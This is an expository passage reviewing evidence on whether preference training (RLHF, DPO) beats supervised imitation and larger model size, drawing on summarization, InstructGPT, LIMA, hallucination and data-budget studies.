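These results are also less informative about RLHF than they may appear. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's commercially available InstructGPT models and had to infer the models' sizes from their names. According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI had trained the largest, davinci-002, by supervised fine-tuning on people's demonstrations and on model outputs with high scores. Reinforcement learning against a reward model came only with its successor, davinci-003. Human judgments therefore affected davinci-002 only through the selection of texts it was trained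 to imitate.

### How ratings change with size

Anthropic, another AI developer, measured how size affects conversational models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) reports about 6,000 comparisons, mostly between models of different sizes given the same prompt, which was designed to make them helpful, honest and harmless. From 197 million to 13 billion parameters, each doubling in size raised the models' Elo scores by about the same amount. Between 13 and 52 billion parameters, the scores hardly changed. People therefore noticed improvements from size alone, but these stopped at about the size where further improvements would have become very expensive.

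In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) added preference training to models of this kind. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies. The researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. Their baseline was a "context-distilled" model, trained to behave as though the helpful prompt were always present. The researchers updated the reward model and the policy with new judgments about once a week, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the updated models. Crowdworkers also preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers warn against assuming the same for real work.

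The effect of feedback on other abilities depended on model size. Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven public tests of knowledge and language understanding. When the prompt contained no examples, RLHF lowered the small models' average and raised the average of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. With examples, the large models did about as well as before RLHF. On TruthfulQA, a test of questions that people often answer with misconceptions, RLHF improved the large models' results, and by more as size increased. The researchers point out that experiments on small models alone could easily lead to the wrong conclusion about large ones.

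Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), working outside the two companies, rebuilt the Reddit summarization experiment in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They used Pythia, a family of openly available models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained each size four times with different random seeds. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, rather than people, judged the summaries. The feedback models' win rate against the reference summaries rose with size, as it had in 2020, and the two larger models outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. Bigger models produced better summaries from the same amount of feedback, which suggests that size matters as well as feedback.

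### Where the small models lost

Feedback did not improve the small InstructGPT on every test. On TruthfulQA, most of the InstructGPT models gave truthful and informative answers more often than GPT-3, but the one with 1.3 billion parameters, which people had preferred to the large GPT-3 on customers' prompts, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its own size. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made up facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Both figures are averages over small and large models, because Ouyang and colleagues had too few such prompts to compare the sizes separately.

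On public benchmarks, RLHF alone lowered scores on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, where a model must pick the sensible continuation of a story, and on translation from French to English. Adding pretraining text to the third step reduced all of these declines, and the final models overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag. They remained behind GPT-3 on DROP, the second version of SQuAD and translation. Labelers liked the outputs about equally with and without the added pretraining text, so their preferences did not reflect the abilities it restored.

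One small experiment shows a task on which size is nearly everything. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), researchers asked models to remove offensive words from a sentence by following written feedback, and counted how often they got it right:

| Model | 350 million | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 8.7% | 38.5% |
| InstructGPT | 1.6% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 35.6% |

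InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on the task at the two larger sizes, and the small models could hardly do it with or without tuning. A win rate over thousands of customers' prompts averages tasks like this with many that a small model can do. The 2022 result would presumably have been different if more of OpenAI's customers had needed exact editing and fewer had wanted ideas and stories.

### Comparisons with newer models

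By 2024, the large models in these comparisons were much better trained, and nearly all had been instruction-tuned. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2024) compared two instruction-tuned models from Meta, the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The researchers had 13 language models summarize 14,000 documents, including news, medical papers, interviews and meetings. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, in place of human labelers, then checked which sentences of each summary were faithful to the document and which key facts the summary included. The researchers used its scores to form about 92,000 pairs of better and worse summaries and trained the 8-billion-parameter model on them with DPO.

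In an automated evaluation, feedback training raised the small model's average score for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness from 0.632 to 0.735, above the large model's 0.671. Nearly all of this lead came from conciseness, where the small model scored 0.659 and the large one 0.487. Both scored 0.931 for faithfulness, and they were close in completeness. The small model had also been trained for the same three qualities that the evaluation measured, while the large one had not. The same training raised the large model's average to 0.779. Feedback training therefore added about 0.10 at either size, and the almost ninefold difference in size added about 0.04 with or without it.

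The improvement depended on the quality of the feedback. Song and colleagues also had the 8-billion-parameter model judge the summaries, giving each a single overall score. Training on those scores lowered the average slightly, to 0.628. Single scores from the 70-billion-parameter judge raised it to 0.662, but only the detailed checks of sentences and facts raised it above the large model's average. A large model was therefore still needed in this experiment to judge the summaries.

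In *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 general-purpose models with fewer than 4 billion parameters on 2,000 news articles. The best two, Phi3-Mini and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, wrote summaries that were comparable to those of 70-billion-parameter models, and shorter. No people judged the summaries. The main score measured how close each summary was in meaning to summaries by two large models, so a small model could approach the large ones on this score but could not be shown to be better.

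Xu and colleagues also disagree with Zhang and colleagues about instruction tuning. They found that it helped the Llama 3.2 models a great deal but made almost no difference to two other families, Qwen2 and InternLM2. Without tuning, InternLM2 with 1.8 billion parameters scored 67.8 out of 100, while Llama 3.2 with 3.2 billion scored 64.3. The benefit of tuning thus depends heavily on the base model, and it was large for GPT-3 in 2020. Instruction tuning adds less to a newer base model that already summarizes on request, although the gains that Song and colleagues measured suggest that detailed feedback can still improve a model after instruction tuning.

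### The results side by side

The last column gives the model's win rate against the opponent, or the two scores where the researchers did not report one.

| Study | Model | Opponent | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 1.3 billion, human feedback | Reference summaries | Labelers | 61% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 13 billion, supervised | Reference summaries | Labelers | 43% |
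| Stiennon and colleagues | 6.7 billion, human feedback | Reference summaries | Labelers | About 70% (65% after length correction) |
| Ouyang and colleagues | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | Labelers | Above 50% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | InstructGPT, 175 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | Labelers | 85% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | InstructGPT, 175 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion, few-shot prompt | Labelers | 71% |
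| Ouyang and colleagues | InstructGPT, 175 billion | SFT model, 175 billion | Labelers | 73.4% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | InstructGPT, 175 billion | GPT-3 tuned on FLAN or T0, 175 billion | Labelers | 78% and 79% |
| Bai and colleagues | Assistant with weekly feedback updates | Professional writers | Crowdworkers | About 57% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Instruction-tuned, 350 million, no examples | GPT-3, 175 billion, no examples | Crowdworkers | Relevance 4.26 to 3.50 (CNN/Daily Mail) |
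| Zhang and colleagues | Instruction-tuned, 350 million, five examples | GPT-3, 175 billion, five examples | Crowdworkers | Relevance 4.07 to 4.34 (CNN/Daily Mail) |
| Song and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion, machine feedback | Llama 3, 70 billion | Automated evaluation | Average score 0.735 to 0.671 |

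## The view that imitation is the wrong objective

A larger model is better at predicting what a person would write, but readers may want something better than what people typically write. On this view, GPT-3 and the 13-billion-parameter summarizer lost to much smaller models because imitating human writing was the wrong training objective, and their extra size only made them better at imitation.

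Ouyang and colleagues called the training objective of GPT-3, a base model, "misaligned" because it learned to predict the next token of a web page, while OpenAI's customers wanted it to follow their instructions helpfully and safely. Supervised fine-tuning addresses much of this problem, because the model then imitates good answers instead of web pages. Stiennon and colleagues went further and argued that imitation is the wrong objective even when people wrote the text for exactly the task at hand. Explaining the results requires this stronger claim, since models trained with feedback also beat models that had already been through supervised fine-tuning.

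### Three faults in the imitation loss

Stiennon and colleagues argue that the imitation loss does not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones, and that it makes the model give probability to poor demonstrations as well as good ones. They also argue that it trains the model only to continue text written by people, although in use the model has to continue its own text.

The loss can be the same for a harmless error and a serious one, because it depends only on the probability the model gave to the word the person wrote, not on where the remaining probability went. Suppose a person wrote "boss", and the model gave that word a probability of 0.25 and put the rest on "manager". The loss at that position is 1.39. The loss is also 1.39 if the person wrote that an employee was "not" on the schedule, and the model gave "not" a probability of 0.25 and put the rest on words that reverse the meaning.

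Readers care a great deal about the difference. In one Reddit post, a woman with two jobs forgot to give one boss her schedule from the other, and so had no shifts that week. The supervised model with 6.7 billion parameters summarized this as "now I have been scheduled for the wrong week". The sentence is fluent and nearly right, but the summary received an overall rating of 3 out of 7. The summary from the feedback model of the same size got this fact right and received a 5.

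Poor demonstrations matter because the loss on a text grows without limit as the probability the model assigns to it approaches zero. If the model gives a careless summary a probability of one in a million and that summary is in the training data, the loss is 13.8. The model can only avoid such losses by giving some probability to careless summaries, in proportion to how often people write them.

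The third fault appears only when the model writes. During training, the model predicts each token from text that a person wrote, but in use it predicts from its own text, including any mistakes. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of tokens, then 38% of its 48-token summaries contain at least one mistake, and after that the model is continuing a text unlike any it learned from. In reinforcement learning, the model instead learns from complete outputs that it wrote itself.

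Scale should help with two of these faults. As a model gets closer to perfect imitation, it makes fewer errors of either kind, and the text it has already generated looks more like human writing. But it also reproduces the poor demonstrations more faithfully.

### The ceiling on a perfect imitator

Let h(y) be the probability that a person writes the text y for a given prompt, and p(y) the probability that the model gives it. The average imitation loss then splits into two parts:

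average loss = −Σ h(y) log p(y) = −Σ h(y) log h(y) + Σ h(y) log [h(y) / p(y)]

The first part measures how unpredictable human writing is. It does not depend on the model and is the floor in the scaling curves. The second part is the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and h are the same. Minimizing the imitation loss therefore means minimizing this divergence, as Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) note in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*. More parameters and data can bring p closer to h, but they cannot reduce the loss further once the two are the same.

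A model that has reached this point produces good, middling and bad texts as often as people do. When judges compare a summary it samples from p with one a person wrote, both come from the same distribution. Swapping them would not change the odds, so each must win 50% of the time (counting a tie as half a win), whatever the model's size.

The 13-billion-parameter supervised summarizer, with a win rate of 43%, was still below this ceiling, and the small feedback model, with 61%, was above it. A perfect imitator of the reference summaries would only match them, so it too would have lost to the small feedback model 61% of the time. A model that imitates these references and samples from what it has learned cannot close that gap by getting larger.

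### Reweighting the human mix

Preference training has a different optimum. The best policy reweights the starting model's probabilities by exp(r(y) / β), as in the derivation of DPO. If the starting model imitates humans perfectly, its probabilities are the human ones, h(y).

Suppose that people write good summaries 50% of the time, middling ones 30% and bad ones 20%, with rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and that β is 1.

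| Summary | Reward | Human share | Share × exp(reward) | Share after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | 50% | 3.69 | 92% |
| Middling | 0 | 30% | 0.30 | 7% |
| Bad | −2 | 20% | 0.03 | 1% |

The fourth column adds up to 4.02, and dividing each entry by that total gives the last column. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the reward differences into win rates. A good summary beats another good one 50% of the time, a middling one 88% and a bad one 98%. Against the human mix, a good summary wins 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 71% of comparisons, a middling one 39% and a bad one 14%. Weighting these three rates by the new shares gives the policy a win rate of 68%.

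The policy writes only summaries that people already write, but it writes the good ones more often. Its imitation loss is 0.79 higher than the perfect imitator's, so a developer who watched only the loss would conclude that the model had got worse.

A model that wrote only good summaries would win 71% of the time, but its imitation loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to half of what people write. Its KL penalty would be only 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, because the penalty is an average over the policy's own outputs, and the summaries it never writes add nothing to that average. Researchers call the imitation loss "mass-covering" because it spreads probability over everything in the data, and the penalized reward "mode-seeking" because it concentrates probability where the reward is high.

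The example assumes that the rewards are right, which is only roughly true of a real reward model.

### Probability as a guide to quality

Stiennon and colleagues tested how well a model's probabilities track quality. They took pairs of summaries that a single model had written for the same post and checked how often a labeler preferred the more probable one. They ran the same check using scores from their reward model and from ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with the reference summary.

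| Model that wrote the summaries | Another labeler | Reward model, 6.7 billion | Log probability, 1.3 billion | Log probability, 6.7 billion | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1.3 billion | 68.6% | 70.8% | 58.7% | 61.9% | 57.7% |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion | 70.8% | 69.7% | 54.5% | 54.3% | 56.9% |
| Human feedback, 6.7 billion | 60.4% | 62.3% | 48.0% | 47.3% | 49.9% |
| Supervised on news, 6.7 billion | 66.9% | 66.5% | 45.7% | 47.6% | 55.2% |

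The log probabilities come from the supervised models. They are somewhat useful on the first row but no better than chance on the feedback model's summaries. Making the supervised model five times larger helped slightly on the first row and made no clear difference on the others. The two sizes assigned the higher probability to the same summary in 87% to 93% of pairs, so the larger model learned nearly the same ranking as the smaller one.

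Length explains some of the disagreement between the probabilities and the labelers. Each extra token lowers a text's probability, and the more probable summary was the longer one in only 26% to 36% of pairs, whereas labelers slightly preferred longer summaries. The feedback model's summaries were also harder to tell apart, since labelers agreed with one another less often on them. But the reward model still agreed with labelers on 62% of those pairs, so it detected differences that the probabilities missed.

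ROUGE also measures how closely a summary matches what a person wrote, and it failed at the same point, falling from about 57% to 50%. Measuring similarity to the references helps little once the summaries are better than the references. The researchers also tried best-of-N sampling with ROUGE in place of a reward model, for N up to 2,048. Quality peaked at a smaller N and at a substantially lower level than with a reward model.

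Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 passes over the labelers' demonstrations. After the first pass, the loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise, which is normally a sign to stop. Yet further passes improved both the reward model's scores for their outputs and the human ratings.

*The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (2024) reports a more extreme case, in which deliberately overfitted language models became terrible at predicting new text but produced writing that people liked much better. For passages of 256 tokens, the preference rate for TinyLlama, a model with about a billion parameters, rose from 4.9% to 34.4%, about the same as for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The small model thus matched a much larger one without any preference data. This is strong evidence that loss on new text is a poor measure of how well a model writes. It is weaker evidence against training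 by imitation, because overfitting is still imitation training, continued past the point where loss on new text is lowest.

### When the most probable text is the worst

The mismatch is easiest to see when a model writes the most probable text it can find. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had a 762-million-parameter GPT-2 continue 5,000 openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 12 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. They also counted how many passages ended in a loop, with a phrase repeated at least three times.

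| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Most probable token at each step | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, which tracks 16 candidate texts at once | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

In one example, GPT-2 continued a story about unicorns in the Andes by naming the same Mexican university over and over. Each repetition of a phrase makes the next more probable, so a model that always chooses the most likely continuation keeps repeating it. Sampling from the full distribution avoids this repetition but often produces nonsense, because tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens each have a small probability and together are chosen too often. Nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 95%, and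 its output comes closest to human text.

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so human writing keeps moving to less predictable but more informative words. They therefore doubted that larger models with the same objective would solve the problem. Their own remedy, nucleus sampling, changes how the model picks words but not how it is trained. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, attribute the problem to the objective itself. Models trained on it give repeated phrases and common words more probability than human usage warrants. They added a term to the loss that lowers the probability of such text, and human judges preferred the resulting model's output, generated with beam search, to text generated with nucleus sampling.

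Probability is still somewhat useful as a guide to quality. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 continuations that ranged from very improbable to very probable. Quality rose with probability up to a point, then fell as the text became repetitive. Less than 0.5% of what the model would normally produce lay beyond that point, so for nearly all ordinary samples, more probable text was better on average. This fits the modest agreement in the first row of Stiennon and colleagues' results.

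Loops also cannot explain much of the summarization result. Holtzman and colleagues note that repetition is less of a problem when the input closely limits the output, as in summarization and translation. Repetition could matter more for InstructGPT, since its customers asked for some kind of writing in nearly half of their prompts.

### Why imitation produces confident falsehoods

Training a model to imitate text would not make it truthful, even if the text were free of errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

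The imitation loss encourages this. Suppose that people who write about someone's birthday always give the date, and that the model has no information about a particular person's birthday. If it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, its loss on the true date is 5.9. If it puts 90% of its probability on "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over the dates, its loss is 8.2. The model with the lower loss is therefore the one that names a date, even though that date is wrong 364 times out of 365.

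Kalai and colleagues prove a general version by comparing writing with an easier task, telling valid statements from errors. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, which contains no errors, and half are errors picked at random. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors and |V| the number of valid statements. Then

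error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in telling them apart) − |V| / |E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability that the model and the training distribution give to statements above the threshold. The proof starts from the fact that twice the error rate on the test is the share of valid statements below the threshold plus the share of errors above it. The model gives each error above the threshold a probability of more than 1/|E|, so together these add at least their share to the model's errors in writing. When δ is small, the model puts about as much probability below the threshold as the training distribution does. Valid statements there can hold at most |V|/|E| of it, so the model must put the rest on errors.

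Training on the imitation loss keeps δ small, because if the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling its probabilities would lower the loss. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is 2/364, since the valid answers are the true date and "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This floor depends on the text, so a bigger model trained on the same text has the same floor.

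The result covers a limited class of facts. In an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that appear more than once in the training data, or about systematic facts such as arithmetic. A model that exactly matched an error-free distribution would not make errors, but it would need an impractical amount of text. The argument also explains little of the gap in summarization, where the facts are in the post being summarized.

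Replacing imitation with a reward does not solve the problem by itself either. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore one that admits uncertainty. They propose telling the model in advance the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

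### Low temperature and prompts that ask for quality

The 50% ceiling applies to a model that samples from everything it has learned. Developers usually lower the temperature, which makes probable tokens even more probable. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Lowering the temperature could make an imitator better than the people it imitates. Different writers make different mistakes, and if each mistake is rarer than the correct version, always choosing the most common version removes them all. In the example with three kinds of summary, a model that always wrote the most common kind would win 71% of the time, more than the policy that preference training produced.

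But that works only because good summaries are the most common. If 20% were good and 50% bad, the most common kind would win 29% of comparisons, while reweighting by reward would raise the win rate to 80%. Even when most summaries are good, each may be worded differently, so the single most probable text may be bland. In one post, a student who has been on a few dates asks whether he and the girl are now a couple. The larger supervised model, at temperature zero, repeated the post's title. Its summary got an overall rating of 2 out of 7, while both feedback models' summaries got a 7.

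Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues built a sampler that applies the temperature to whole texts and discards the most probable ones, which tend to be repetitive. It did poorly against the standard methods. This result weakens one possible defense, that the usual method is too crude because it lowers the temperature one token at a time and can miss a text whose later words are very probable.

Stiennon and colleagues used a temperature of zero for all their models, including the supervised baselines. For the supervised models, this raised ROUGE scores more than an increase in size did. Even so, the 13-billion-parameter supervised model's summaries lost to the reference summaries more often than they won. With low temperature, an imitator isn't limited to 50%, but that doesn't explain why the feedback models did so much better at the same temperature.

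A prompt can also ask for good work. The training text includes excellent writing, often with signs of its quality, and a model that imitates well should continue a promising opening to the same standard. The result depends on how reliable the signs are. Suppose that in the example the words "an excellent summary" accompany 60% of the good summaries, 30% of the middling ones and 20% of the bad ones. Given those words, a perfect imitator would write good summaries 70% of the time and win 59% of comparisons. If the words accompanied only good summaries, it would win 71%.

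This is a serious objection to the comparison with plain GPT-3, where a prompt with examples closed about half of the gap in log-odds. The other half may have remained because GPT-3's training text contained too few reliable signs of quality, or because the model used them poorly. These signs are human judgments that the text contains incidentally, and preference training collects such judgments deliberately.

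Xiao and colleagues argue that preference training is itself a form of imitation. They show that fitting a reward model amounts to imitating the outputs labelers chose, if one approximates the sum over all possible outputs using only the two in each pair. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy toward the distribution the reward model defines. Supervised training on the chosen outputs would produce the same policy if the data covered every possible output and computing power were unlimited. They suggest that it does worse in practice because it spreads probability over everything in the data instead of concentrating it on the best outputs. If they are right, much of the trouble with imitation comes from the choice of texts to imitate.

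## The view that the demonstrations were at fault

The large supervised models may have lost because they imitated poor texts. The supervised summarizers learned from the one- or two-line summaries that Reddit users had added to their own posts, without pay or instructions. The feedback models also learned from labelers whom OpenAI had trained, supervised and paid for thousands of hours. On this view, the experiment compared careless data with careful data at least as much as imitation with feedback.

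For example, the young man who asked for advice about a date at the beach summarized his own post as "First date after 3 years in a relationship". He left out that the date was his first ever and was the next day. The feedback model's summary included both facts, but supervised training had taught the models to give high probability to summaries like his.

Stiennon and colleagues had already removed many of the worst summaries. Their reward model scored the discarded summaries more than 0.5 points lower on average than those they kept, or odds of about 1.6 to 1 in favor of a kept summary. But they acknowledge that a fair test of supervised training would have required a similar amount of labeler time for writing good demonstrations, which they could not afford.

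To match the small feedback model, we estimate that the 13-billion-parameter supervised model would have needed demonstrations that beat the Reddit users' summaries about 67% of the time. That is how often the small feedback model would beat the supervised model, by the earlier estimate. Our estimate for the demonstrations assumes that the supervised model would have fallen short of better summaries by the same margin as it did of the Reddit users' summaries.

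Labelers could perhaps have written such summaries. When Stiennon and colleagues asked them to improve existing summaries with small edits, other labelers preferred the edited version about 85% of the time. That figure probably overstates how much better the edited summaries were, since people can tell near-copies apart more consistently than unrelated texts. Still, the result shows that labelers could easily find something to improve.

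### News summaries that lost to the first three sentences

News summary datasets show how poor human-written targets can be. On CNN/Daily Mail, labelers rated an article's first three sentences higher than its reference summary, 6.23 to 5.54. Part of this lead came from length, because the three sentences averaged 475 characters and the references 314. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that three-sentence extracts as long as the references would have scored 5.68, still slightly higher than the references.

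The researchers found missing key points and added facts in 20 of 143 cases. In those 20, labelers had rated the three sentences at least 3 points higher than the reference, while the reference led by that much in only 7 cases. Without the 20 cases, the references' relative score would have risen by about 0.5 points, so a minority of very bad summaries caused most of the difference.

A model that imitated these references perfectly would also score 5.54, slightly worse than copying the opening of the article. But an imitator can score higher than its references if it doesn't reproduce their occasional mistakes. T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model trained on the same references, scored 5.92 with summaries of about the same length. It copied 69% of its word pairs from the articles, compared with 37% for the references, and copying is a fairly safe way to avoid adding false facts.

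XSum, a dataset of BBC articles, has worse references. Each reference is the article's bold opening, which the dataset's creators removed from the article, so a fact that appeared only there looks invented. In the human evaluation by Zhang and colleagues, crowdworkers judged only 37% of these references faithful to the article. Pegasus and BRIO, two models fine-tuned on the references, did better than the references themselves, at 57% and 58%. The largest InstructGPT model reached 97% with no examples, but fell to 77% when the prompt contained five of the references. Poor demonstrations therefore made summaries much less faithful here, even from a model that could already do the task well.

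### Summaries from paid writers

Zhang and colleagues then paid for better summaries. They hired six freelance writers who had passed a trial and asked them to summarize 100 of the articles in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. A summary took 12 to 15 minutes, and the writers earned $4 for each. Crowdworkers rated a sample of the results on the same scales as before:

| Source of summaries | Faithful to the article | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
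|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |

The writers' work was far better than the references and about as good as InstructGPT's. Six judges who directly compared 100 pairs were evenly divided overall between the writers and InstructGPT. But the judges hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was only 0.07, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and each judge had a fairly stable preference for one source or the other.

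This supports the view that the demonstrations were at fault. A model that imitated these writers perfectly would have matched the best summarizer in the study, so the imitation loss would not have prevented a model from reaching that level. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot rule out that fine-tuning on better data would give much better results.

One detail suggests otherwise. The writers mostly used their own words, while InstructGPT copied long passages. One judge had also written summaries in the same style as the other writers, yet preferred InstructGPT's 57% of the time. With 100 comparisons, that result could easily be chance. But if people prefer to read a different style from the one they write in, even careful demonstrations will not fully reflect what judges want.

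At four or five summaries an hour, a thousand hours would produce 4,000 to 5,000 demonstrations, only about 4% of the number of Reddit summaries in OpenAI's dataset. Whether the missing baseline could have worked therefore depends partly on whether a few thousand good demonstrations are enough.

### LIMA and its thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tried to show that even fewer are enough. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no preference data. Most of these examples came from websites where people answer questions or write instructions and stories. For example, they took top-voted answers from Stack Exchange and discarded those that were too short, too long or written in the first person. They wrote 200 of the answers themselves in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant.

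Crowdworkers compared the model's answers with those of other systems on 300 new prompts, and could declare a tie. The share of comparisons in which LIMA's answer won or tied was:

- 65% against OpenAI's davinci-003, which had been through reinforcement learning from human feedback
- 58% against Google's Bard
- 46% against Anthropic's Claude
- 43% against GPT-4

These figures include ties, so they are higher than LIMA's win rates. Crowdworkers preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. But LIMA did better than both davinci-003 and a copy of LLaMA that the researchers had fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples.

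Smaller tests suggested that quality mattered more than quantity. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, with and without their quality filters, and had ChatGPT grade the model's answers from 1 to 6. The filters raised the average grade by half a point. Using up to 16 times as much filtered data brought no further improvement. Adding 30 conversations to the 1,000 examples also reduced the large model's failures in dialogue from 15 of 42 replies to 1 of 46.

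Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style to answer users in. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If they are right, OpenAI could have afforded enough good demonstrations.

LIMA is weaker evidence about feedback than it seems, though. LIMA and davinci-003 started from different base models, and Zhou and colleagues did not give LLaMA preference training for comparison. Most of the test prompts (230 of 300) came from colleagues of the people who wrote the training examples, and the two groups had discussed the work beforehand. The researchers also warn that good examples take a lot of mental effort to write, and that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product.

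*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) later found that a thousand examples of good style do not teach every task. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school math problems. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of new problems and the math-trained model 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, comparing their answers, preferred the LIMA-trained model's 84.4% of the time and the math-trained model's 0.24%. Comparisons that reward a chatbot's style can therefore hide a large difference in accuracy, and LIMA's main evaluation consisted of such comparisons.

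The researchers also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors barely fell after the first 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling with more. Across math, coding and other tasks, performance rose as a power of the number of examples, with no sudden plateau at 1,000.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) offers a version of the hypothesis that may be compatible with these results. The paper measures how long a program must be to make a given model perform well at a task. Programs of a few kilobytes were enough to adapt a pretrained model to math, translation and following instructions. But a short program can exist even if a few examples aren't enough to find it. A few thousand good demonstrations might well be enough for summaries and general advice, but probably not for math.

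### Dividing one budget between demonstrations and judgments

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) came closest to the missing baseline in *Balancing the Budget*, which reports more than a thousand training runs. They gave each model a fixed number of examples, from 100 to 20,000, divided between demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and pairs of outputs for preference training, mostly with DPO. The share of demonstrations was 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or zero. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school math problems. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

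With fewer than about 1,000 examples in total, using only demonstrations worked best. With more, a mixture of demonstrations and preference data worked best, and the best share of preference data grew as the total increased. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did about as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

Training on preference data alone brought the smaller models little or no improvement on any task. The larger ones eventually improved at summarizing and following instructions, but only modestly at math. The researchers traced the weak math results to the base model's tendency to answer in a word or a phrase. DPO penalizes moving far from the starting model, which made it hard for the model to learn to write out the steps. Training on demonstrations first, with less than 10% of the budget, taught the model the right format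 and raised math performance by 15% to 20%.

These comparisons treat a demonstration and a judgment as equally expensive, so Raghavendra and colleagues also tried other prices. Using GPT-4o, they had paid $0.0023 for each demonstration, about twice the $0.0011 they paid for each judgment. For human work, they cite estimates that are roughly equal, at $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a judgment. They recalculated the math and instruction results with a demonstration costing anywhere from a fifth as much as a judgment to ten times as much. Spending mainly on demonstrations made sense only for small budgets, or when demonstrations were much cheaper than judgments. The $4 summaries from freelance writers would cost about six times as much as a $0.67 judgment, which would favor preference data even more.

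This is fairly strong evidence that preference data adds something beyond a larger supply of demonstrations. It is less conclusive for summarization, where the demonstrations were again Reddit users' own summaries rather than carefully written ones. GPT-4o judged both the summaries and the helpful answers, so any bias it has toward certain styles would affect both results. The other two tasks, following instructions and math, were checked automatically, and models generated both their demonstrations and their preference data. Preference data still helped with following instructions, even though no careless people had written the demonstrations. In math, the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

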